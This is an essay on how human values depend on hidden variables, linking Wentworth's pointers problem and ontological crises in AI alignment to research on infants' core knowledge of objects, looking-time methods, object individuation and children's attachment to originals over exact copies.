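# Core knowledge and intuitive theories: the hidden things that human values are about

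## Why human values depend on hidden variables

Intuitive theories and core knowledge are two ideas from cognitive science about how people come to represent things they cannot directly perceive. An intuitive theory is an everyday, mostly untaught set of assumptions about what exists in some domain and what causes what, such as that people act on what they want or that a dropped cup falls. Core knowledge is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's name for a few systems that emerge early in infancy and represent things such as objects, agents and places. Psychologists study both mainly to find out how minds develop. Both are also relevant to what people value, because people cannot see or hear much of what they care about, such as a friend's happiness or whether a colleague meant the harm she did.

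A woman sees her friend smile and infers that he is happy. She observes the smile, but his happiness is a latent variable, which is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly and that the model's user must infer from observations. If she first thinks he is as likely to be happy as not, and that he smiles 90 per cent of the time when he is happy and 30 per cent of the time when he isn't, then by Bayes's rule the smile should raise her confidence that he is happy from 50 to 75 per cent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). But she wants him to be happy, not merely to see him smile or to be confident that he is happy. If he is smiling to hide unhappiness, she doesn't have what she wants, even if she never finds out.

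### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) builds a general argument on cases of this kind. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. He was trying to explain why it is hard even to say what such a system should learn, but his premises are about people.

He starts with an idealised agent to stand in for a person. The agent has a world model, a network of variables X that cause one another, and a utility function u(X) that scores the possible states of that network. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], the score averaged over everything the agent is unsure of. Only a few of the variables are observations, and the rest are latent. Trees, rocks and cars are latent because the agent infers them from light and sound. Molecules are latent too, and even a perfect reasoner with a video of a tree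 could not work out where each of its atoms is. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about photon counts, so u is mostly a function of latent variables.

The agent can only calculate E[u(X)], its estimate, but it wants u(X) itself to be high. Someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never learn whether they are. Someone may also value the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or think about. Wentworth's model allows for this because the agent only needs to know how utility changes with the things its actions affect, and can leave the rest of the network uncomputed. But if nothing a person does affects the stranger, watching that person's choices cannot show how much the stranger matters to them. More data of the same kind may not help either, since a happy smile and a rictus grin can look alike.

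A variable in someone's model may not refer to anything real. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts actually to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of working out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. He thinks there is hope for some variables. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one helps to predict the next, and an alien with a very different model could pick out the same pattern. This is the thinking behind "natural abstraction", the idea that many different learners would arrive at the same high-level variables.

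An older form of the difficulty concerns agents that change their minds about what exists. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that must make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The agent treats carbon atoms as basic until it discovers nuclear physics and finds that its universe contains no basic carbon atoms. The common-sense solution is to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon, but Yudkowsky knew of no general formula that yields this answer.

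The argument applies to agents that care about the real state of things, not to those that value only their own experiences. Wentworth's evidence that people are the first kind is mostly introspection. De Blanc considered avoiding the problem in artificial agents by defining an agent's goal over its percepts, which stay the same kind of thing when its model of physics changes. He rejected this because builders want changes in the world, not in a signal. He remarked that humans and other animals rely on this sort of reward partially, "but not entirely so". Whether people care about the real state of things is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one variable to another.

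### Intuitive theories and core knowledge

If values are about the variables in people's models, it matters what those models contain. *Intuitive theories* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2017) argues that everyday understanding of physics and psychology works like a program that people can run forwards to predict events and backwards to explain them. Like a scientific theory, an intuitive theory has an ontology of concepts and a system of causal laws that relate them. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum stress that its vocabulary is more abstract than a bare description of events would need. For example, a woman's hand moving towards a cup can be described as just a movement, but people explain it by saying that she wants water and believes there is some in the cup. They don't observe the want or the belief. They posit them, which means treating them as existing in order to explain or predict what they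 do observe. Positing them is useful when it predicts what she will do on finding the cup empty.

Children may posit some hidden things without having to work out a theory first. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues for six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The place system represents the distances and directions between places. The object system represents bodies as solid and as moving on continuous paths. The agent system represents agents as causing changes and acting efficiently towards goals, and the social system represents social beings as sharing experiences and forming lasting relationships. Spelke places all six systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they work from birth, automatically and without awareness, but like belief, they deal with properties nobody can perceive directly,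 such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind an act. In the terms used here, they are inborn systems for positing latent variables.

Many of the twenty-five commentaries on the précis argued that Spelke grants infants too little inborn structure, and three argued that she grants too much. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) corrected her definition of "innate". A system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective informational encounter with the things it represents. The reply also shows how much of what people value the six systems leave out. The object system is abstract and too poor to tell a toy duck from a shoe. Spelke concedes that her book does not address what babies know about themselves, and she thinks moral evaluation is probably learned. The six systems also do not include one for hidden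 essences, the unseen natures that people suppose make a tiger a tiger. If human values depend on selves and essences, people get those variables from elsewhere or from a core system that nobody has yet established.

### What looking time measures

Infants cannot say what they assume about the world, so psychologists infer it, most often with the violation-of-expectation method. The experimenter shows an infant one event that fits an expectation and one that violates it, and times how long the infant looks at each. Longer looking at the unexpected event suggests that the infant had the expectation.

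The method grew out of a dispute with Jean Piaget, who had seen that infants under eight or nine months did not search for an object they had watched someone hide, and concluded that hidden objects no longer existed for them. But the infants might simply have been too clumsy to search. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment that Baillargeon and two colleagues published in 1985 to avoid this problem. They showed 5.5-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, until the infants' looking fell to a preset level (habituation). Then they put a box in the screen's path. In one test event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing.

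Infants may have looked longer at the full swing because they had already been watching that movement, and infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. Baillargeon's controls suggest otherwise, since the preference vanished when the box was out of the screen's way or absent. Another experiment comes closer to showing that infants posit hidden objects. A tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but did not appear in the window, and 5.5-month-olds looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared when the experimenters first showed infants two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. Margoni and colleagues take this to mean that the infants explained the event by a second, hidden rabbit. This interpretation fits the view, defended by Perez and Feigenson (2022) in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*,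 that surprise does more than raise an infant's general arousal.

Looking-time studies have long had critics. Paulus (2022) answers the question in his title, *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, with "Not anymore". He argues that long looking need not mean surprise, since people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and that surprise need not reveal the particular knowledge the experimenter has in mind. He cites a model by Schöner and Thelen that reproduces the rotating-screen results using only processes of activation and inhibition. He also points out that older children, tested by search or by verbal answers, sometimes fail to show the understanding that researchers attribute to babies from looking studies, and complains that defenders can dismiss any such failure by calling the other test too demanding.

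That last complaint is fair, especially where looking time is the only evidence. For objects, Spelke replies that studies of infants' reaching corroborate all the findings her book cites. Stahl and Kibbe (2022), answering Paulus directly, also defend the method as an important tool. But even Margoni and colleagues, one of whom helped invent the method, acknowledge that it gives only yes-or-no answers. Looking twice as long at one violation as at another does not show that an infant is twice as surprised.

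Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) ran the best test so far of what drives infants' looking, in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, all about solid objects or single agents, and took three consecutive trials from each: the last trial before the test, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. The expected event always looked new in some way, so the increase in looking from the pre-test trial to the expected event measures the effect of visual novelty. The further increase from the expected to the unexpected event measures the effect of the broken expectation. If infants respond only to how things look, the same factors should predict both increases.

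The two effects were about the same size, 0.239 standard deviations for visual novelty and 0.290 for broken expectations, or roughly two seconds of looking each. Visual novelty had a larger effect in studies that habituated infants fully than in those that showed a fixed number of trials, and in infants who habituated faster. Neither factor made a difference to the effect of broken expectations. That effect was smaller in studies of older infants, though perhaps only because researchers give older infants harder tasks. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event. Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.166 or 0.228, depending on the method, but both figures are clearly above zero.

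The effect is therefore not noise, and a single preference for visual novelty explains it poorly. But the meta-analysis does not settle Paulus's second link, because it separates two processes without showing what an infant represents when it looks longer at the unexpected event. It also does not cover studies of false beliefs or fairness, where his doubts are strongest. Results from other measures are mixed. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) found that 6-month-olds looked longer both at a plainly new object and at one that the experimenters had secretly switched. Social looking distinguished the two cases, but looking time did not. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured pupil size across four domains of knowledge and found no clear effect, though they tested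 only 21 infants.

### Positing a thing and caring about it

All this evidence is about whether people posit a variable, which is a separate question from whether their values depend on it. An infant's stare at a screen that swings through a box, for example, is not evidence about what the infant values. People posit many things they don't care about, such as the weight of a stone they are stepping over.

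To find out whether someone values a latent variable, we have to change the variable while keeping the appearances fixed. For example, we can compare two cases in which the friend's smile, his words and everything the woman will ever learn about him are the same, but he is happy in only one. If she prefers the case in which he is happy, she values his happiness itself and not just the appearance of it. If she is indifferent, she wanted only the smile. It is also useful to test the reverse, by keeping him happy and removing the smile.

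The person answering has to know about the hidden difference, but the person in the story must not. Otherwise the answers can mislead. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as the others. From such rankings the system may wrongly learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported, because the rankings reflect people's estimates of each world rather than their values. Telling people the hidden fact avoids this mistake, but people who hear that a smiling man is secretly miserable may not quite believe it, or may assume that the truth will eventually come out.

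### Four senses of stability

A variable can be "stable" in people's thinking in at least four senses. One is that it appears early, before teaching or much experience could have supplied it. Researchers test this with looking-time studies.

Core knowledge may persist into adulthood, and Spelke holds that it does. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that infants look longer at many events that adults rate as surprising. This suggests that the infant's system persists, but adults could have replaced it with another that gives the same answers.

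Infant studies have so far done little to test agreement across cultures. Kunin and colleagues think their samples were probably mostly White and from North America and Western Europe. Spelke calls core knowledge the species' "most basic common ground", partly because the properties it represents are useful in every environment. That is a good reason to expect agreement across cultures, but it still needs to be tested.

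Finally, a variable may survive when people learn a better theory of the world. The other kinds of stability don't ensure this. A belief in ghosts could arise in early childhood, last into old age and appear in every culture, even though ghosts don't exist. De Blanc ended his paper by urging researchers to study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, a question Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy discussed in replies to Wentworth. A variable can also survive only in part. Once the diamond-making agent has learned to count protons, it can still care about carbon, but it now knows of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds and has two extra neutrons. Its old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 would count.

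## Physical objects

People never see all of a cup at once. Its front hides its back, other things can hide parts of its front, and a closed cupboard hides all of it. People still assume that one solid object is there the whole time. They infer the object from partial views, which makes it a latent variable. Infants seem to assume such objects exist within a few months of birth.

### What an infant counts as an object

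In *Initial knowledge*, Spelke (1994) proposed that infants reason about objects using three principles, none of which depends on an object's colour, shape or use. Cohesion means that a moving object stays in one piece and does not merge with other objects. Continuity means that an object follows exactly one connected path through space and time, and that nothing obstructs this path. Many psychologists list the second condition separately as solidity, meaning that two objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time. Contact means that objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch.

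Adults partly agree with this definition. Spelke points out that they don't count a shadow as a material body, nor the dust floating about a room as one body. A shadow can jump from a table to the floor, and two shadows can cross without blocking each other. But adults readily talk about, own and care about things that don't fit the definition. A heap of sand loses its boundaries when someone shovels it, and water splits and merges as it pours. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, concluded that five-month-olds have no system for reasoning about things like sand piles. However, Hespos, Ferry and Rips reported in 2009 that infants of that age expect liquids and solids to behave differently.

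Parts are another mismatch. Adults see the handle of a cup as a thing with its own name, but it moves with the cup, so by the cohesion principle it is only a region of a larger object. In the experiments of *Gestalt relations and object perception*, infants treated two touching things of different colours as one unit unless the two moved apart. A cup on a saucer may therefore be a single object to an infant until somebody lifts the cup.

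### The partly hidden rod

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, studied how infants decide whether the visible parts of something belong to one object. They showed four-month-olds a black rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. When the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and a broken one, made of two short rods with a gap between them. Infants who assumed that the original rod continued behind the block should find the broken rod new. Looking time rose by 32.2 seconds when the broken rod first appeared, but by only 0.6 seconds for the complete one. A comparison group, who had watched only the top of the rod move, showed no preference.

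Half of the infants who saw the whole rod slide were actually watching two aligned pieces, with the gap between them hidden behind the block. Any of these infants who perceived a single rod had inferred something that wasn't there.

When the rod was stationary, however, looking rose by similar amounts for the complete rod (3.5 seconds) and the broken one (4.6 seconds), even though the visible ends matched in colour and lined up, which is enough for an adult to see a single rod. In another experiment, infants noticed when the rod's visible ends became shorter, so they had not simply ignored it. Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants had no definite impression of the hidden part, much as adults have none of what lies behind their heads.

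Spelke describes a later version in which the infants sat in a moving chair. They perceived one connected rod when the rod moved, even if the chair moved with it and kept the rod's image in the middle of their view, but not when only the chair moved. Their perception depends on the rod's motion through the room, which they must infer from a changing image.

### The rotating screen and the familiarity objection

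Part of the object was always visible in the rod experiment, but the drawbridge experiment from the previous section hid a box completely (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*). A screen seemed to swing through the place where the box was standing, and the box was out of sight for about 10 of the 12 seconds in each swing. The event is odd only to someone who assumes that the box is still there and that the screen cannot pass through it, so the experiment tests continued existence and solidity together. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the method with younger infants, and Hespos (2012) cites the result as evidence that infants have the expectation at three and a half months.

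But the impossible event was also the one with the familiar movement. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that this could explain everything. In their model, looking time starts from a general level L. A change in the screen's movement since habituation adds an amount CS, and no change subtracts it. A change in whether the box is present works the same way, with an amount CB. An impossible event adds P, and a possible one subtracts it. The 1985 test events then come out as:

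- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference between them is 2P − 2CS. Infants will look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprises them (P is positive), but also if it doesn't and they prefer a movement they already know (P is zero and CS is negative).

To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events, then tested them on all three and a fourth. They concluded that novelty and familiarity determined how long infants looked, and impossibility played no part. In a second experiment, infants who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation.

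The best reply to the familiarity account is still the control condition, in which the box was out of the screen's way. That account predicts a difference of −2CS here too, but infants showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full swing first did prefer it, but only in the first of three pairs of trials. In the main experiment, infants preferred the impossible event in all three pairs, whichever event they saw first. The familiarity account therefore fits the 1985 data poorly. Still, Bogartz and colleagues used nearly the same events and found no effect of impossibility, so the rotating-screen experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

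### Shelves, walls and collisions

In *Origins of knowledge* (1992), Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues tested solidity and continuity with other events. Four-month-olds watched an object fall behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor. The experimenters then put a shelf above the floor, dropped the object behind the screen again, and revealed it either on the shelf or on the floor. Infants looked longer when it was on the floor, even though it had landed there every time before. In a version with horizontal motion, infants distinguished possible from impossible outcomes at two and a half months.

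Here too the impossible outcome was the familiar one, so Bogartz's objection might apply again. A follow-up, *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994), helps to answer it. Six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden object ended up where no connected, unobstructed path could have taken it, but not when it violated inertia by ending up somewhere it could not have reached by moving smoothly. In the inertia test they tended, if anything, to prefer the outcome that looked less familiar. A general preference for familiar outcomes would have made them look longer in both tests.

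The 1992 experiments also found that young infants do not reason in accord with gravity. Spelke takes this as evidence that infants do not learn the principles from experience. Infants constantly see things fall, but objects enter and leave their view whenever their eyes move, so a learner should pick up gravity before continuity. She adds that a child must be able to single out objects before learning how they behave. These arguments work well against the idea that infants learn the patterns they see most often. They are less decisive against the idea that infants look for rules without exceptions because, as Spelke notes, visible objects always move continuously but often don't fall.

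Some experiments do not distinguish between the principles listed. Hespos observes that a ball turning up on the far side of a wall could violate either solidity or continuity. It may have passed through the wall, or it may have stopped existing on one side and started existing again on the other. William Ball devised a separate test of contact in 1973. One object moved behind a screen, and then a second object, half-hidden at the other side, started to move. Infants who had watched this later looked longer at a fully visible event in which the first object stopped short of the second, as though they had assumed a collision behind the screen.

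Measurements of pupil size give less support to the idea that infants represent hidden objects at an early age. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports that the older infants' pupils showed that they expected a hidden object, while the younger infants' did not. The result at 18 months suggests that the method works, so the failure at 10 months is some evidence against the claim that infants represent hidden objects automatically from the start. The 2025 pupil study by Michel and colleagues did not support that claim either.

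### What infants do with an object that broke the rules

In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration* (2015), Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson studied what infants do after a surprise. They showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or hover without support, then let them play with it and a new toy. These infants spent a larger share of their time on the surprising toy than infants who had seen an ordinary event spent on theirs. They tended to bang the toy that had seemed to pass through the wall and to drop the one that had seemed to hover. In a separate experiment, infants were better at learning that a toy made a certain sound if it had just seemed to do something impossible.

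The banging and dropping are harder to explain away than long looking. General excitement might make an infant handle a toy more, but it would not explain why she bangs one toy and drops the other. Later work by Perez and Feigenson also suggests more than general excitement, because infants lost their special interest in the toy once they had seen an explanation for its behaviour. But infants have had plenty of time to learn by 11 months, and they have evidently learned about support, which Spelke does not count among the core principles.

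### Why two-year-olds search in the wrong place

Two-year-olds often look for a dropped ball underneath a shelf that would have stopped it, even though four-month-olds seem to know that a ball cannot fall through a shelf. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned the shelf experiment into a search game. Thirty two-year-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen to the stage floor three times. The experimenter then inserted a shelf, put one cup on it and another below it in full view, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. Only 12 of the 30 children reached for the upper cup. Other children, who had seen no ball fall and had to guess, chose the upper cup 25 times out of 30, probably because it was easier to reach, so convenience is unlikely to explain why children in the main experiment chose the lower one.

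They were apparently searching where they had seen the ball before. When the shelf had been in place from the beginning, 80 per cent chose correctly. To make the task more like the infant version, the researchers then removed the cups and left the ends of the shelf visible, and in another experiment they skipped the initial demonstrations. Two-year-olds still ignored the barrier. By two and a half, 14 of 15 children solved the original task.

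Clumsiness may keep young infants from searching, but it doesn't explain why two-year-olds fail, since they pass the hardest of Piaget's search tasks. A critic such as Paulus can argue that infants never had the principle. But the two tasks also require different abilities. Infants see where the ball ended up and only have to register that something is wrong, while toddlers have to predict where it will be and use that prediction to choose where to reach. A system could be good at noticing impossible outcomes without supplying the predictions needed to guide reaching.

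If so, a variable can be present in a child's mind and still be unusable for some purposes, which can mislead anyone who infers the child's values from behaviour. A child who reaches under the shelf wants the ball and would be disappointed by an empty cup. But an observer who assumed that she was using everything she knew might conclude that she preferred the lower cup.

### Adults, and people outside wealthy countries

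Adults appear to keep the infant's system and build on it. Kinzler and Spelke review experiments in which adults attend to moving objects according to cohesion, continuity and contact, and can follow only three or four at a time. Adults also know about finer categories such as foods and tools, but when a task stretches their attention, they often stop using these distinctions to track objects, while still relying on the core properties. But their stated beliefs can differ from the core system. Spelke (2022) points out in *What Babies Know* that adults who explain how the earth moves around the sun do not believe that objects influence each other only by touching.

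The evidence from infants covers very little of the world. The rod and screen experiments both used infants from the Philadelphia area, and Bogartz and colleagues recruited theirs around Amherst, Massachusetts. Kinzler and Spelke support the claim that the object system is universal by citing the Pirahã, an isolated people in the Amazon, who distinguish objects from other things and show the same limit on how many they can track. This is good evidence that the system does not depend on schooling or on having many number words. It is much weaker evidence about infancy, since Pirahã adults, like adults anywhere, have spent their lives among solid objects.

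### What people can value with this concept alone

Hoping that a bicycle is still in the shed requires little more than an infant's concept of an object: a body that continues to exist when out of sight and stays put unless something moves it. The same concept is enough for wanting a fence to keep out a neighbour's cow, or a vase to arrive unbroken, since a smashed vase is no longer one connected body.

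"Intact" is a crude notion at this level, because a watch with a broken mainspring is still a whole solid body. Wanting the watch to work requires an idea of what watches are for. A farmer's grain is not an object in this sense, though each sack of it is. If a thief swaps the bicycle in the shed for one exactly like it, there is still a whole bicycle in the usual place, and whether the owner has lost anything depends on whether she cares which bicycle it is.

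## Particular objects and why an exact copy is not enough

Suppose a thief steals a woman's bicycle and leaves an exact copy in the shed. The two bicycles differ only in where they have been. They are exactly alike but not numerically identical, because numerical identity means being one and the same thing. If the owner wants her own bicycle back, she cares about something she can't discover by inspecting the one in the shed. The bicycle's identity is a latent variable that she can infer only from its history.

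Questions about number and identity also need a concept of what counts as one thing, which philosophers call a sortal. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) point out that "how many are there in a pack of cards?" has no answer until someone says whether to count cards or suits. The most general sortal for physical things is "object", and we identify objects by their place and path, as in Spelke's continuity principle. More specific sortals, such as "car", add conditions. When a crusher flattens a car, a solid body is there throughout, but at some point there is no longer a car.

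### How infants count objects they never see together

Infants seem to first tell objects apart by where they are and how they move. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, showed 4-month-olds two narrow screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the outer side of one screen and went back, then an identical object did the same at the other screen. Nothing crossed the gap. When the screens were removed, infants looked longer at one object than at two. Since the objects looked the same, the infants could only have inferred that there were two because nothing had crossed the gap. In this limited sense, 4-month-olds already distinguish being the same object from looking the same.

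Xu and Carey asked whether infants can also count objects by kind. They showed 10-month-olds a yellow toy duck that came out from one side of a single wide screen and went back, then a white ball that came out from the other side and went back. The infants never saw the two together. The experimenter then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. An adult would be surprised to see only one.

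Infants prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one. In the baseline condition, where they saw only the final displays, they looked at two toys for 11.7 seconds and at one for 8.3. Infants who had first watched the duck and the ball appear alternately showed a similar preference, looking for 10.3 and 7.3 seconds. But when the experimenter briefly showed both toys together at the start, the preference disappeared (6.8 and 6.7 seconds).

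The 10-month-olds had noticed that the toys were different, since they grew bored when the same toy kept coming back but not when the duck and the ball alternated. They also failed the test with bottles, cups and other things their parents described as familiar, where 13 of 16 looked longer at two objects than at one. Infants succeeded at 12 months, when only 4 of 16 looked longer at two of the familiar objects. Xu and Carey also report that 12-month-olds who had seen two different toys come out of a box, one at a time, reached into it about twice, while those who had seen a single toy come out twice reached in about once.

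The change comes at about the age when infants begin to understand nouns, and words may help cause it. In Xu and Carey's data, 10-month-olds whose parents said they understood at least two of the words for the test objects looked equally long at one and two objects. Those who understood fewer kept the baseline preference. Xu and Carey called this result preliminary because they had not designed the experiments to test the effect of words.

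Xu (1998), in *The Role of Labeling in Acquiring Kind Concepts in Infancy*, tested the idea by having a voice name the toys. Nine-month-olds who heard "a ball" and "a duck" looked longer when there was only one toy, but those who heard "a toy" both times looked longer when there were two. The study had only 24 infants, and the direct comparison between the two groups did not reach statistical significance. Infants also seem to infer more than shape from names. In *Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?*, 10-month-olds expected objects with different names to make different sounds.

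### Earlier success, and an explanation of the failures

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suspected that the duck-and-ball task was hard for another reason. Infants have to follow what happens at the screen, remember it, and compare it with a new scene once the screen has gone. They called this event mapping and proposed testing infants on a single continuing event instead.

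In one such test, a ball and a box appeared in turn at opposite edges of a screen too narrow to hide both. Infants looked for a long time. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, took this to mean that the infants knew there were two objects and saw that both could not fit behind the screen. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, reports that infants can use objects' features in such tasks from four and a half months.

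*Why Not Just Features?* offers a more sceptical interpretation, that infants register features and changes in features without representing individual objects. This could explain why a ball that seems to become a box attracts infants' attention. But if they notice only the change, the width of the screen should not matter. The sceptical view is also hard to reconcile with Spelke's two-screen experiment, where the objects looked alike, unless an object's position counts as one of its features.

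In later experiments, infants apparently had no expectation about what they would find when two different objects were hidden, though they did when there was only one. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) describes 12-month-olds who saw two red cups with different patterns come out from behind a screen in turn. They were not surprised when the screen was lowered to reveal only one cup, or even none. Infants who had seen the same cup come out on both sides were surprised to find nothing. In another experiment, 9-month-olds saw a toy wolf and a ball come out of a box in turn and go back in. They showed no surprise when someone shook the box and it made no sound. If the experimenter had first taken one of the toys away, leaving one in the box, they expected a noise.

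To explain this, Stavans, Baillargeon and their colleagues proposed that two systems count the objects. The object-file system opens a file for each object, but it can tell objects apart only by category, including rough categories of place such as "behind the screen". The physical-reasoning system also uses features the infant has learned are relevant, such as size or pattern. If two cups differ only in pattern, the object-file system counts one object and the physical-reasoning system counts two.

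While the event continues, the physical-reasoning system guides the infant, so she does well on tests like the narrow screen. When the event ends, she can store it in memory only if the systems agree on the number of objects. If they disagree, she has no expectation. If one cup stays in view beside the screen, its location lets the object-file system open a second file, and the infant succeeds.

Xu and Carey's explanation requires infants to know stable kinds, such as ball and duck, that objects don't switch between. On the two-system account, any difference in category should be enough for infants to infer two objects. Lin and colleagues tested this with 14-month-olds and two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. One cylinder had earlier rested on a base and the other had held the base up. When the cylinders appeared one at a time at a screen, infants expected to find two objects.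 Nine-month-olds also expected two objects when tested with a block and a cylinder, after seeing displays of similarly shaped objects.

"Former support" is hardly a kind of thing, so these results count against the view that infants need kinds. But much of the evidence for the two-system account comes from Baillargeon's own group. Also, the claim that infants have no expectation is based on their not looking longer, which could have other causes.

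None of these cues would help the owner of the bicycle, because the copy is the same kind of thing as the original and has all the same features. She can tell which is hers only by following its path or relying on someone who did.

### The copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested whether children care which of two identical-looking objects they get. They showed children a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy anything. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped in the replicas from behind a screen, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children were between 3 and 6 years old and first watched the machine copy a piece of wood or a rubber animal, according to *Cognitive Metaphysics*. The next object to be copied was a toy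 they had brought from home.

Some children had brought an attachment object, something they took to bed every night, and others a favourite toy. Children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object than for a favourite toy. A quarter of the children with attachment objects refused to let the machine copy the object, and most of the rest of this group wanted the original back.

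A second study used an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Children often valued it more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object. Children therefore prefer an original when it has a particular connection to themselves or to someone important, rather than preferring originals in general.

### Rival explanations

The children might have doubted that the copy was perfect, or feared that the machine would damage the toy. The comparison with favourite toys partly answers this, because those children saw the same machine. But a small doubt matters more when a child cannot sleep without the object. Children also don't assume that such a machine copies everything. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, 5- and 6-year-olds thought that a copied hamster shared more of the original's physical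 properties than of its memories. Doubt about the copy could therefore still explain part of the result, especially for the children who refused.

Resale price explains the children's choices poorly. A worn blanket is worth almost nothing to anyone else, and the object compared with the Queen's possession was also valuable. Price is a more plausible explanation for adults, since someone may want a film star's jacket only because other people do.

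Association is harder to separate from caring about the object itself. If a blanket comforts a child because its look and feel remind her of bedtime, a perfect copy should comfort her equally well. But if it comforts her because she knows it is the blanket she has always slept with, the association depends on the blanket's history, and is not really a rival to the explanation that she cares about that particular blanket.

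Some psychologists think that owners treat possessions as part of themselves. *Putting your money where your self is* reviews this idea of an "extended self", along with Diesendruck and Perez's observation that children do not clearly separate objects from their owners' moral qualities. The idea could explain why an attachment object matters more than a favourite toy, but it does not yet explain why an exact copy would not become part of the self just as easily. A child who keeps track of an object's owners and past could treat the copy differently, and young children have some ability to do this.

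Hood thinks people prefer originals because they assume that an object has an underlying property that gives it its identity. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) proposed more specifically that people believe physical contact transfers some of a celebrity's essence to their possessions. According to the summary of the findings in *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014), people who were more sensitive to contagion had a stronger desire for the possessions of celebrities they viewed positively and a stronger aversion to those of celebrities they viewed negatively. Fame alone should not make an object repellent, and a general taste for memorabilia would not explain why the same people feel both the desire and the aversion more strongly. But the evidence is correlational, and people who are sensitive to contagion may also react more strongly to an object's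 mere association with a celebrity.

Contact with a person cannot be the whole reason why originals matter, because people also value original things that nobody famous has touched.

### Originals in the United States and India

Gjersoe and colleagues asked about 240 American and Indian adults, recruited online, to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person considered one object, either a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated what the original and the copy were worth, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

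| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Both groups valued the original bone and rock far more than the copies, and to a similar degree. They differed over the objects connected with a person. Americans valued a copy of the sweater 50 points less than the original, while Indians valued it only 11 points less, and that 11-point difference could have been due to chance.

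Indian respondents may have cared less about an American president, so the researchers repeated the study with 609 new respondents, who imagined a sweater belonging to their favourite living celebrity. This time Indians valued the original sweater more than its copy, but the difference was still larger among Americans.

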